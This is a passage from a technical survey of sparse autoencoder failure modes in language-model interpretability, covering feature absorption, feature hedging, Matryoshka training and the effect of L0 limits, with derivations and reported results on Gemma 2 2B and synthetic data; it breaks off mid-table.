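First letters give a convenient hierarchy to test in language models because a word like "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activation at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in activation space, and tested it on unseen tokens. They searched the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction.

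One or two latents usually stood out for each letter, but no autoencoder classified the letters as well as the probes. At low L0, the chosen latents rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. At high L0, they caught more of the right words but also fired on more of the wrong ones.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S but stayed at zero on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction.

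To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's raw score for "S" fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent before setting it to zero. The model therefore relied on the part of this latent that pointed toward "starts with S", not just on its representation of the word.

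An autoencoder can also divide a broad concept without hiding any of it. In layer 0, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Researchers call this feature splitting, and it is less of a problem because a user can find both latents and combine them. The absorption measure therefore has to allow for it:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
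2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each token, estimate how much removing each latent would affect the model's answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

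The absorption rate is then

$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on Llama. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

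The derivation suggests that width matters because a wider dictionary has room for more latents that represent individual words, and each of these can absorb its word's first letter. A lower L0 makes it more valuable to represent the word and its letter with one latent.

The measure probably underestimates absorption. It leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the letter's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so changing the latents at the original word no longer has much effect.

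The gaps can also interfere with editing. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by setting the original letter's latent to zero and giving the new letter's latent its usual value. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. The edit changed the answer completely for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption may explain some of these failures, since setting an already silent latent to zero does nothing.

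### Later measurements

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, extended the test to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Their version also detects partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the new measure replaces the removal experiment with each latent's direct contribution to the probe direction. For a probe direction $p$, the share that latent $i$ contributes is

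$$\frac{z_i\, (d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p} .$$

This works at every layer, though it no longer tests whether the model uses the contribution.

On Gemma, absorption again fell as L0 rose, and it increased with width for every type of autoencoder. The increase was small only for Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested training also gave them the least absorption. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had the most. Better reconstruction did not guarantee less absorption, since gated autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance than autoencoders trained with p-annealing, another sparsity method, but had more absorption.

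The width result may partly reflect differences in training, because Karvonen and colleagues trained every dictionary on the same amount of data, and individual latents in the wider ones may have received less training. The pattern differed considerably on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents spelling less reliably.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, rose as dictionaries became wider and sparser, in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders of three widths.

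At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Zhu and colleagues report absorption scores of 0.24 for TopK, 0.25 for JumpReLU and 0.27 for their own AbsTopK, where 0 means no absorption. On Pythia-70M, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.53. In the SoftSAE comparison, TopK's absorption was worse with 20 active latents than with 80, which fits the trend of more absorption at higher sparsity.

Differences as small as those between TopK and JumpReLU may be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that several SAEBench measures could not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. It did not test the absorption measure, because that measure diagnoses one specific failure and not general quality. The broader trends with width and sparsity are more convincing, since separate groups found them with different autoencoders.

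Most of this evidence concerns spelling, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Developers already try to reduce absorption during training. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders use a Matryoshka loss, which is known to reduce it.

### When one broad latent replaces several specific ones

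*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a latent for the broad feature replaces the specific latents altogether. It models each specific feature as $v + \alpha r_i$, where the whole family shares the direction $v$, and $r_i$ is unique to the feature and perpendicular to the other directions.

Suppose $k$ of these features are active under an L0 penalty. Separate latents reconstruct them exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single latent along $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

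$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 for two active features and 0.33 for four. With one active feature, using the broad latent never gives a lower loss. The formula therefore does not explain why the "starts with S" latent is silent, since only one word is present at a time.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs on synthetic data and found the switch within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. Because this comparison involved no training, it mostly confirms the algebra. In trained TopK autoencoders, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings.

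They also compared decoder vectors in Pythia-160M autoencoders with directions for families of related words, such as "fruit" and its members. On families not used to develop the measure, the decoder vectors followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. They had planned a different measure but replaced it after finding that it depended mainly on family size.

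### A test with neither recovery nor merging

The derivation of absorption uses two perpendicular features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests what training does with many overlapping features. The experiment follows MAIS-O43, an open problem in a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The aim is to map when an autoencoder recovers the true features and when it merges them.

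The synthetic data contain 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, called nested pairs, the second feature can occur only with the first. The other features each occur independently on one input in 32, with strengths between 1 and 2. An average input contains eight features if no pairs are nested and about four if all are.

Plascencia trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty for 200,000 updates, each using all 262,144 training inputs. Ten settings with 20 random starting points each gave 200 runs. The main outcomes have strict definitions:

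- *Recovery* means that every true feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- A *merge* is a latent within a distance of 0.05 from a weighted sum of two features. Both weights must be at least 0.1, and the latent's cosine similarity with each feature must be at most 0.90. The absorbed vector $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ would qualify, since its similarity with each feature is 0.71.

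No run recovered the full dictionary, and no run contained a merge. The averages for eight of the ten settings were:

| Nested pairs | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features matched at 0.90 or above | Active latents (true features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.580 | 0.0 | 123 (8) |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 80 (6) |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 75 (6) |
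| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 78 (6) |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 115 (6) |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 122 (6) |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.473 | 0.2 | 115 (4) |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 120 (6) |

The reconstruction error was well below 1% of the input's squared length, but only 215 of the 51,200 features across all runs had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The best of 256 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.35 with a given feature. Training had moved the dictionary closer to the true features than that, but usually left it far from them. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase.

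The codes were also much too dense. The share of latents that fired was 10 to 28 times the share of true features present. This ratio was lowest in the dictionary with 512 latents, but even there the number of active latents was about 20 times the number of features present.

In 64 dimensions, the best code never needs more than 64 active latents, because any non-negative code with more can be replaced by one with at most 64 that gives the same reconstruction with no higher L1 penalty. The encoder averaged at least 75 active latents in all ten settings, so it did not produce the best code even for its own dictionary. Some of the excess may be tiny values, though, since any value above $10^{-8}$ counted as active.

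Plascencia continued the runs with $\lambda = 0.003$ for another 200,000 updates, but the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. When training used random batches of 4,096 inputs, the usual practice, the median cosine reached 0.739 after about 60,000 updates and then stayed there.

Batch training was also about 64 times faster, which allowed runs on all 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and width in the original problem. None of these 3,300 additional runs recovered the dictionary or produced a merge. Recovery was impossible in 1,100 of them because they had only 128 latents for 256 features. Among the rest, the best setting matched 4.6% of the features on average.

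Nesting made little difference to these results. But nesting also reduced the frequency of the second feature in a pair from one input in 32 to one in 1,024, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of rarer features.

### The lowest loss and the result of training

Levine's agenda proves that the best dictionary for two nested features has one vector along the broad feature and one along the scaled sum, as derived above. Plascencia's autoencoders did not learn such pairs, but their training may still have reached the minimum of its loss, because the proof assumes the best possible code for every input, whereas an autoencoder has to compute its code in one pass.

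Because of this amortisation gap, the true dictionary could have a higher loss than the diffuse one once the encoder's errors are included. Runs from all 20 starting points in a setting ended with nearly the same loss, so a bad start is probably not the explanation. Plascencia also lists the number of features, the finite data and the path of training as possible causes, and leaves the question open. It would help to start some runs from the true dictionary, because if their loss stayed below that of the diffuse runs, training had missed a better solution.

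Finding no merges is weaker evidence than finding no recovered features, because the merge criterion is stricter. A latent can be 18 degrees away from a true feature and still count as a match, but it must lie within 3 degrees of the plane through two features to count as a merge. A latent that combined two features with a modest amount of a third would fail this test. The evidence against recovery is also stronger because the median similarities were far below 0.95.

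All the runs used the same feature directions and architecture, and none used a method for reviving dead latents. Other selection rules may do much better. TopK, for example, recovered nearly all the equally frequent features in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

For most letters in Gemma Scope, one or two first-letter latents clearly stood out, and the "starts with S" latent was a fairly good classifier despite its exceptions. These latents do not fit the diffuse pattern either, and absorption describes their failures well. For most other concepts in a language model, however, researchers have no labels they could use to check whether a latent has a few exceptions or never matched a true feature.

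## How a small dictionary mixes correlated features

Absorption requires one latent for the broad feature and another for the specific one. A smaller dictionary may have a latent for only one of two correlated features, and that latent then tends to include part of the other feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). They attribute it to the reconstruction error, so it can occur even without a sparsity penalty.

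### One latent for two features

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur together on 10%, and the other inputs are empty. The autoencoder has a single latent and no biases. Its encoder row and decoder column are the same unit vector,

$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2 .$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent represents feature 1 alone, and at 45° it is an equal mixture. The reconstruction is the projection of the input onto $l$. This leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ on $f_1$. On $f_1 + f_2$, which has a squared length of 2, the error is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. The expected error is therefore

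$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The error is 0.100 at $\theta = 0$. A small tilt towards $f_2$ increases the error on inputs with feature 1 alone by an amount proportional to $\theta^2$, but reduces the error on inputs with both features by an amount proportional to $\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the total. The minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or $\theta \approx 16.8°$, where the error is about 0.070.

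If feature 1 occurs alone with probability $p$ and alongside feature 2 with probability $q$, the minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. An earlier forum post by the same group, also titled *Feature Hedging*, gives an equivalent quadratic equation and notes that the best latent is pure only if the two features never occur together. Swapping the example's probabilities, so that feature 2 accompanies feature 1 three times out of four, makes the best angle 40.3°, close to the 45° of an equal mixture.

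The best $l$ is also the leading principal direction of the uncentred data, the direction that captures the most squared length. The average squared length of an input is 0.5. This direction captures 0.430, and the remaining 0.070 is the reconstruction error. With one latent, the autoencoder is therefore doing principal component analysis, which finds this direction whether or not it matches a feature.

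An L1 penalty hardly changes the result. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss with penalty weights of 0 and 0.1 and reported the same minimum for both. In the formula above, a weight of 0.1 moves the best angle away from $f_1$ by less than 0.2°.

### When a stronger penalty helps

Chanin and colleagues also trained one-latent autoencoders on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. This time the autoencoder had biases, including the baseline $b_{\text{dec}}$ that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs. The four cases differed in how often feature 2 occurred with and without it:

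| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Feature 2 in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | No mixing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative | No |

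A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent has the value 1 whenever feature 1 is present and is otherwise silent. The reconstruction can then contain one fixed amount of $f_2$ when the latent is on and another when it is off. Squared error is lowest when each amount equals the average for those inputs. The baseline supplies the average when the latent is off, and the decoder column supplies the difference,

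$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1).$$

This difference is 0 for independent features, 0.2 for the hierarchy, 0.1 for the positive correlation and −0.1 for the negative correlation. In the trained hierarchical autoencoder, the latent's cosine similarity with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $f_1$. This ratio is slightly more than 0.2 because the encoder row also tilts, which makes the latent fire more strongly when feature 2 is present. The angle formula accounts for this and gives 0.24.

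Even when the features were independent, the autoencoder did not represent feature 2 correctly. Its baseline learned the direction $f_2$ with a length of 0.2, although the data contained no constant component. Chanin and colleagues describe the baseline as a latent that is always on and so forms a hierarchy with every other feature.

The sparsity penalty can prevent mixing only when mixing makes the latent fire on more inputs. With a positive correlation, feature 2 sometimes occurs without feature 1, and a latent that includes part of $f_2$ also fires on those inputs. In this case, the latent mixed the features at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. In the hierarchy, feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so mixing adds no firings. With a negative correlation, the encoder row contains a negative part of $f_2$, which can only lower the latent's value, so mixing adds no firings there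 either.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second latent, it recovered both features in the positively and negatively correlated cases. With positive correlation, it did so even at the low penalty weight that had previously led to mixing. In these tests, hedging therefore required both correlated features and too small a dictionary.

### How hedging differs from absorption

Both problems can arise from the same pair of hierarchical features, depending on whether the specific feature has its own latent.

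| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation required | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Broad latent's encoder row | Subtracts the specific feature | Adds part of it |
| Broad latent's decoder column | Stays on the broad feature | Adds part of the specific feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

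Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore tends to increase hedging. Absorption makes a broad latent fail to fire on some relevant inputs, whereas a hedged latent may fire on the right inputs but add an unwanted direction when used to edit the model's activations.

In the experiments of Chanin and colleagues, hedging tilted a latent's encoder row and decoder column in roughly the same way. A high similarity between the two vectors is therefore compatible with hedging, and a mismatch would point more towards absorption. This weakens an argument by Zhang and colleagues, who describe hedging as a mismatch between the two vectors. They argue that hedging cannot explain their results on Pythia-160M, because the median cosine similarity was 0.94 for the latents they checked at layer 6.

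### Replacing the squared error

If squaring the error encourages mixing, using the length of the error without squaring it might prevent this. In the first example, the expected length of the error is

$$0.3\sin\theta + 0.1\,|\cos\theta - \sin\theta| .$$

This is 0.100 for the pure latent, which is the overall minimum, and 0.212 for the equal mixture. More generally, the pure latent is best when feature 1 occurs alone at least 1.4 times as often as it occurs with feature 2. Below that ratio, the equal mixture is best.

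The *Feature Hedging* post combines the two losses in a method called snap loss. Training begins with the squared error, which has a single minimum in these examples, and later switches to the unsquared error. Snap loss removed hedging in the one-latent tests with hierarchical, positively correlated and negatively correlated features. With five latents and 20 features, it also worked well when the correlated features had a firing rate of 10%, but not at 15%. It failed when a broad feature always occurred with at least one of its 14 specific features.

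On language models, snap loss did not clearly change reconstruction or the SAEBench scores. The researchers suggest that hedging in these autoencoders is either too severe for snap loss to correct or too slight to notice. Experiments on toy models can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how strongly a language model's features are correlated.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

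To look for hedging in a language model, researchers can add latents to an autoencoder and check how the existing latents change. If an existing latent had included part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the existing latent's decoder column should move away from that feature. Absorption does not move that column, so Chanin and colleagues measure only the decoder to avoid mistaking absorption for hedging.

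Their test takes a trained autoencoder with $L$ latents and makes two copies. One copy receives $N$ new latents, and both then train on the same additional text. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two copies in the decoder column of old latent $i$, with all columns scaled to unit length. The *hedging degree* is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\| \Big),$$

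where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the $N$ new decoder columns and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the space spanned by $N$ random ones. In words, $h$ is the average amount by which old latents changed along the new latents' directions, beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance is substantial. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of an arbitrary change.

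Chanin and colleagues used $N = 64$ on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each autoencoder on 250 million tokens, then trained the extended and unextended copies on another 250 million. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma. Hedging fell as width increased and was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but no autoencoder reached zero hedging, even at 65,536. Hedging varied little between layers. A very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, though much less than a narrow dictionary did.

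BatchTopK autoencoders had more hedging than L1 ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as in the toy test. But BatchTopK also used a learning rate about four times as high and typically had 25 active latents per input, compared with about 50 for L1. Because $h$ is not divided by the total size of the change, training that moves the decoder columns further may raise $h$ for that reason alone.

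The value of $h$ also depends on $N$. For one BatchTopK autoencoder with 8,192 latents, $h$ rose with $N$ until $N$ reached about 250. With $N = 64$, $h$ captures only mixing with features that the 64 new latents pick up, so it is useful for comparing autoencoders but not for estimating the total mixing in each one.

In a separate experiment, *Feature Hedging* started with 64 latents on Gemma 2 2B and added 64 at a time until there were 512. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the old decoder columns lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size, and this share fell as the dictionary grew.

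One case also fits this explanation. Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. Of the old latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently also carried part of the style-sheet feature.

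### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a training loss to reduce absorption in wide dictionaries. They order the latents and choose several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, the first $m_2$ must do the same, and so on:

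$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the AuxK term that revives dead latents. With a ReLU autoencoder, each level also has its own L1 penalty.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose the inner level contains only the broad latent, and the input is $f_1 + f_2$. If the broad latent fires at 1, the inner level has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire because the specific latent reconstructs both features, the inner level reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. With an L1 weight of 0.1, the total loss on this input is 1.30 for the faithful dictionary and 2.14 for the absorbed one. In an ordinary autoencoder, the absorbed dictionary had the lower loss.

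Bussmann and colleagues observed the difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name, and its latent for female words still fired on both.

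They also trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK and five levels, the smallest with 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the comparison with an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder was:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train. Their reconstructions explained less variance than those of the alternatives, but at higher L0 the language model performed about equally well with either.

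The inner levels, however, are small dictionaries, so they hedge. If an inner level has a latent for a broad feature but none for the specific features under it, its squared error is lower when the broad latent includes part of them. The outer levels contain the missing latents, but the inner level's loss is computed without them. The *Feature Hedging* post tested this on 20 synthetic features, using levels of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The three innermost latents represented the three broad features but also included parts of the specific ones.

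Bussmann and colleagues had reported nearly clean recovery on similar data, with only small overlaps between latents and the wrong features. They drew the level sizes at random at every training step instead of fixing them, which may explain some of the difference. Hedging also weakens an argument by Zhang and colleagues, who predict when Matryoshka autoencoders will use latents for specific features. Their prediction assumes that the innermost latent points exactly along the direction shared by the whole family, but squared error tends to pull it towards the family's more specific features.

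### Changing the weight of each level

For hierarchical features, hedging adds part of the specific feature to the broad latent's encoder row, and absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving the loss at each level its own weight, $\beta_m$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the outermost to 0 gives the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

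In a synthetic test, a broad feature was present on 25% of inputs, and each of three specific features was present on 15% of those. There was one inner level, with one latent. With an inner weight of 0, the broad latent's encoder row subtracted the specific features. When the inner loss alone determined the broad latent, the row added them. With a weight of 0.25, these two effects nearly cancelled, and the autoencoder represented all four features almost perfectly. Training started from the correct dictionary, so the test shows that this weight roughly preserves the solution but doesn't show whether training would find it from a random start.

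The right weight also depends on how often each specific feature occurs. When the three specific features occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the broad feature, no single weight suited all of them. The best compromise, about 0.17, still left slight absorption for the rarest feature and slight hedging for the most common. Chanin and colleagues suggest that learning a separate weight for each latent might work better, but did not try it.

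Chanin and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight, so a multiple of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Over ten runs per setting, multiples around 0.75 did better than both the standard Matryoshka loss and an ordinary autoencoder at detecting concepts from single latents, avoiding feature splitting, and removing the latents for one class without damaging classifiers for other classes. Absorption remained low. But higher multiples did better on a related test, which removes a misleading cue from a classifier, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed.

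*SynthSAEBench* compares autoencoders on data whose true features are known, using 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents of the five types tested, despite explaining relatively little variance. Their average F1 score for detecting the matching true feature peaked at about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1. This fits hedging, in which mixing correlated features improves reconstruction but makes individual latents less accurate.

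## What happens when too few or too many latents may be active

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. When an input contains more features than the limit allows, some of them have no active latent. The active latents can then lower the reconstruction error by including part of the omitted features. Mixing can lower the error in the same way when the dictionary is too narrow.

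Suppose that the perpendicular features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have their own latent. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on 10%. On the inputs with both, the limit leaves room for one latent, and feature 1's latent takes it. This latent has the value 1 on both kinds of input, so it adds the same decoder vector $v$ to both reconstructions. The expected squared error on these inputs is

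$$0.3\,\|f_1 - v\|^2 + 0.1\,\|f_1 + f_2 - v\|^2 .$$

With the correct vector, $v = f_1$, the error is 0.100, all of it from the missing $f_2$. The weighted average of the two inputs, $v = f_1 + 0.25 f_2$, gives the lowest error, $0.3 \times 0.0625 + 0.1 \times 0.5625 = 0.075$. The coefficient is 0.25 because feature 2 is present on a quarter of the inputs where the latent fires. But the latent now adds some of feature 2 to every input with feature 1, including the three quarters that don't contain feature 2. A wider dictionary would not fix this, since feature 2 already has a latent.

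### Limits below the true number

With synthetic data, researchers know how many features are present in an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this number the true L0. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with limits above, below and equal to it.

The smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number present per input, was 2. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. When the autoencoder's L0 was also set to 2, it learned all five features exactly.

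BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch, so L0 need not be a whole number, and the researchers next tried 1.8. They started this run from the correct dictionary to rule out a bad starting point as the cause, but training still moved the latents away from it. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they gained a negative component of $f_0$.

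The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. It did not occur when the features were uncorrelated. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features. The pattern was noisier but still visible when the features overlapped slightly.

Negative components could be common in language models because many concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Editing an activation with that latent would push the activation in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. They suspect this helps explain why steering models with sparse autoencoders has often worked poorly, but they did not test this explanation.

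A larger test had 50 perpendicular features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it again learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was at least partly wrong, and those for the most frequent features were the worst. On 100,000 inputs, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Training to minimize this error therefore favored the wrong dictionary.

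### Two theorems about low limits

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that a low limit makes the correct dictionary suboptimal. Both theorems assume perpendicular features of unit length, as many latents as features, encoder rows equal to the decoder columns, and no biases.

In the simpler theorem, two features sometimes occur together, and only one latent may fire. The dictionary with the lowest expected error then contains a latent that mixes the features. In a numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4, but the error falls to 0.154 if feature 1's latent points along $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$.

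Feature 2 never occurs alone in this example, so the absorbed pair, $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, is an even better dictionary. It reconstructs every input exactly with one active latent. A low limit can therefore lead to absorption or to the mixing described here, depending on which features occur together.

The more general theorem covers any number of features and TopK with any $k$. It assumes that exact ties between latents never happen, and that some pair of features $i$ and $j$ sometimes occur together on an input where latent $i$ fires but latent $j$ misses the top $k$. Under these conditions, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error.

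The proof tilts latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}} .$$

On the inputs where latent $j$ is missing, the tilt lowers the error by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. On all other inputs, it raises the error by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ at most, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. The slope of the expected error at the correct dictionary is

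$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}\big[m_i m_j \mid A\big],$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present without its latent, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Both strengths are positive, so the slope is negative and some tilt always helps.

The theorem applies whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ features, not only when the limit is below the true L0, which is the case Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present. If inputs contain two features on average, some will usually contain three or four, so training still favors mixing features in a TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$. BatchTopK can use extra latents on those inputs, which is consistent with its exact recovery at an L0 of 2. The researchers did not train TopK autoencoders but expect their BatchTopK results to apply to them. The theorem suggests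 that TopK may need a higher limit than BatchTopK on the same data.

The theorem also doesn't fully match the experiments. It predicts a positive tilt whenever two features occur together, even if they are independent. But the trained autoencoders showed no mixing when the features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the sign of the slope follows the correlation, but the formula cannot produce a positive slope.

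The baseline $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the theorem leaves out, may explain the difference. With a baseline, a latent has to add only the difference from it, as in a narrow dictionary, and that difference can be negative. In the opening example, suppose that $f_2$ is also present but missing from the reconstruction on half of the inputs where feature 1's latent is inactive. The best baseline is then $0.5 f_2$, and the best decoder vector is $f_1 - 0.25 f_2$. If that share were 25%, as it is where the latent is active, the best decoder vector would be $f_1$, with no mixing.

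### Limits above the true number

A limit that is too high also causes errors, because many incorrect dictionaries can then reconstruct every input exactly, just as the correct one can.

Suppose that every input contains either $f_1$ or $f_2$, never both, so the true L0 is 1. Consider the incorrect dictionary

$$l_1 = \frac{2f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{5}}, \qquad l_2 = \frac{2f_2 - f_1}{\sqrt{5}} .$$

If two latents may fire, this dictionary reconstructs every input exactly, because $f_1 = \tfrac{\sqrt{5}}{3}(2 l_1 + l_2)$ and $f_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt{5}}{3}(l_1 + 2 l_2)$. The correct dictionary does too, and TopK has no penalty that would favour the one with fewer active latents. If only one latent may fire, the incorrect dictionary leaves a squared error of at least 0.2 on every input, while the correct one still leaves none.

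*L0 Is Not a Neutral Hyperparameter*, a forum post, shows the two kinds of error side by side. It uses 20 perpendicular features, 19 of which are positively correlated with $f_0$, and gives the true L0 as roughly 5. BatchTopK autoencoders with 20 latents learned the following:

| L0 | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 3 | More of $f_0$ in the other latents than at 4; latents for the ten most frequent of the other features were useless |
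| 4 | Some of $f_0$ in every other latent; the five most frequent of the other features were worst affected |
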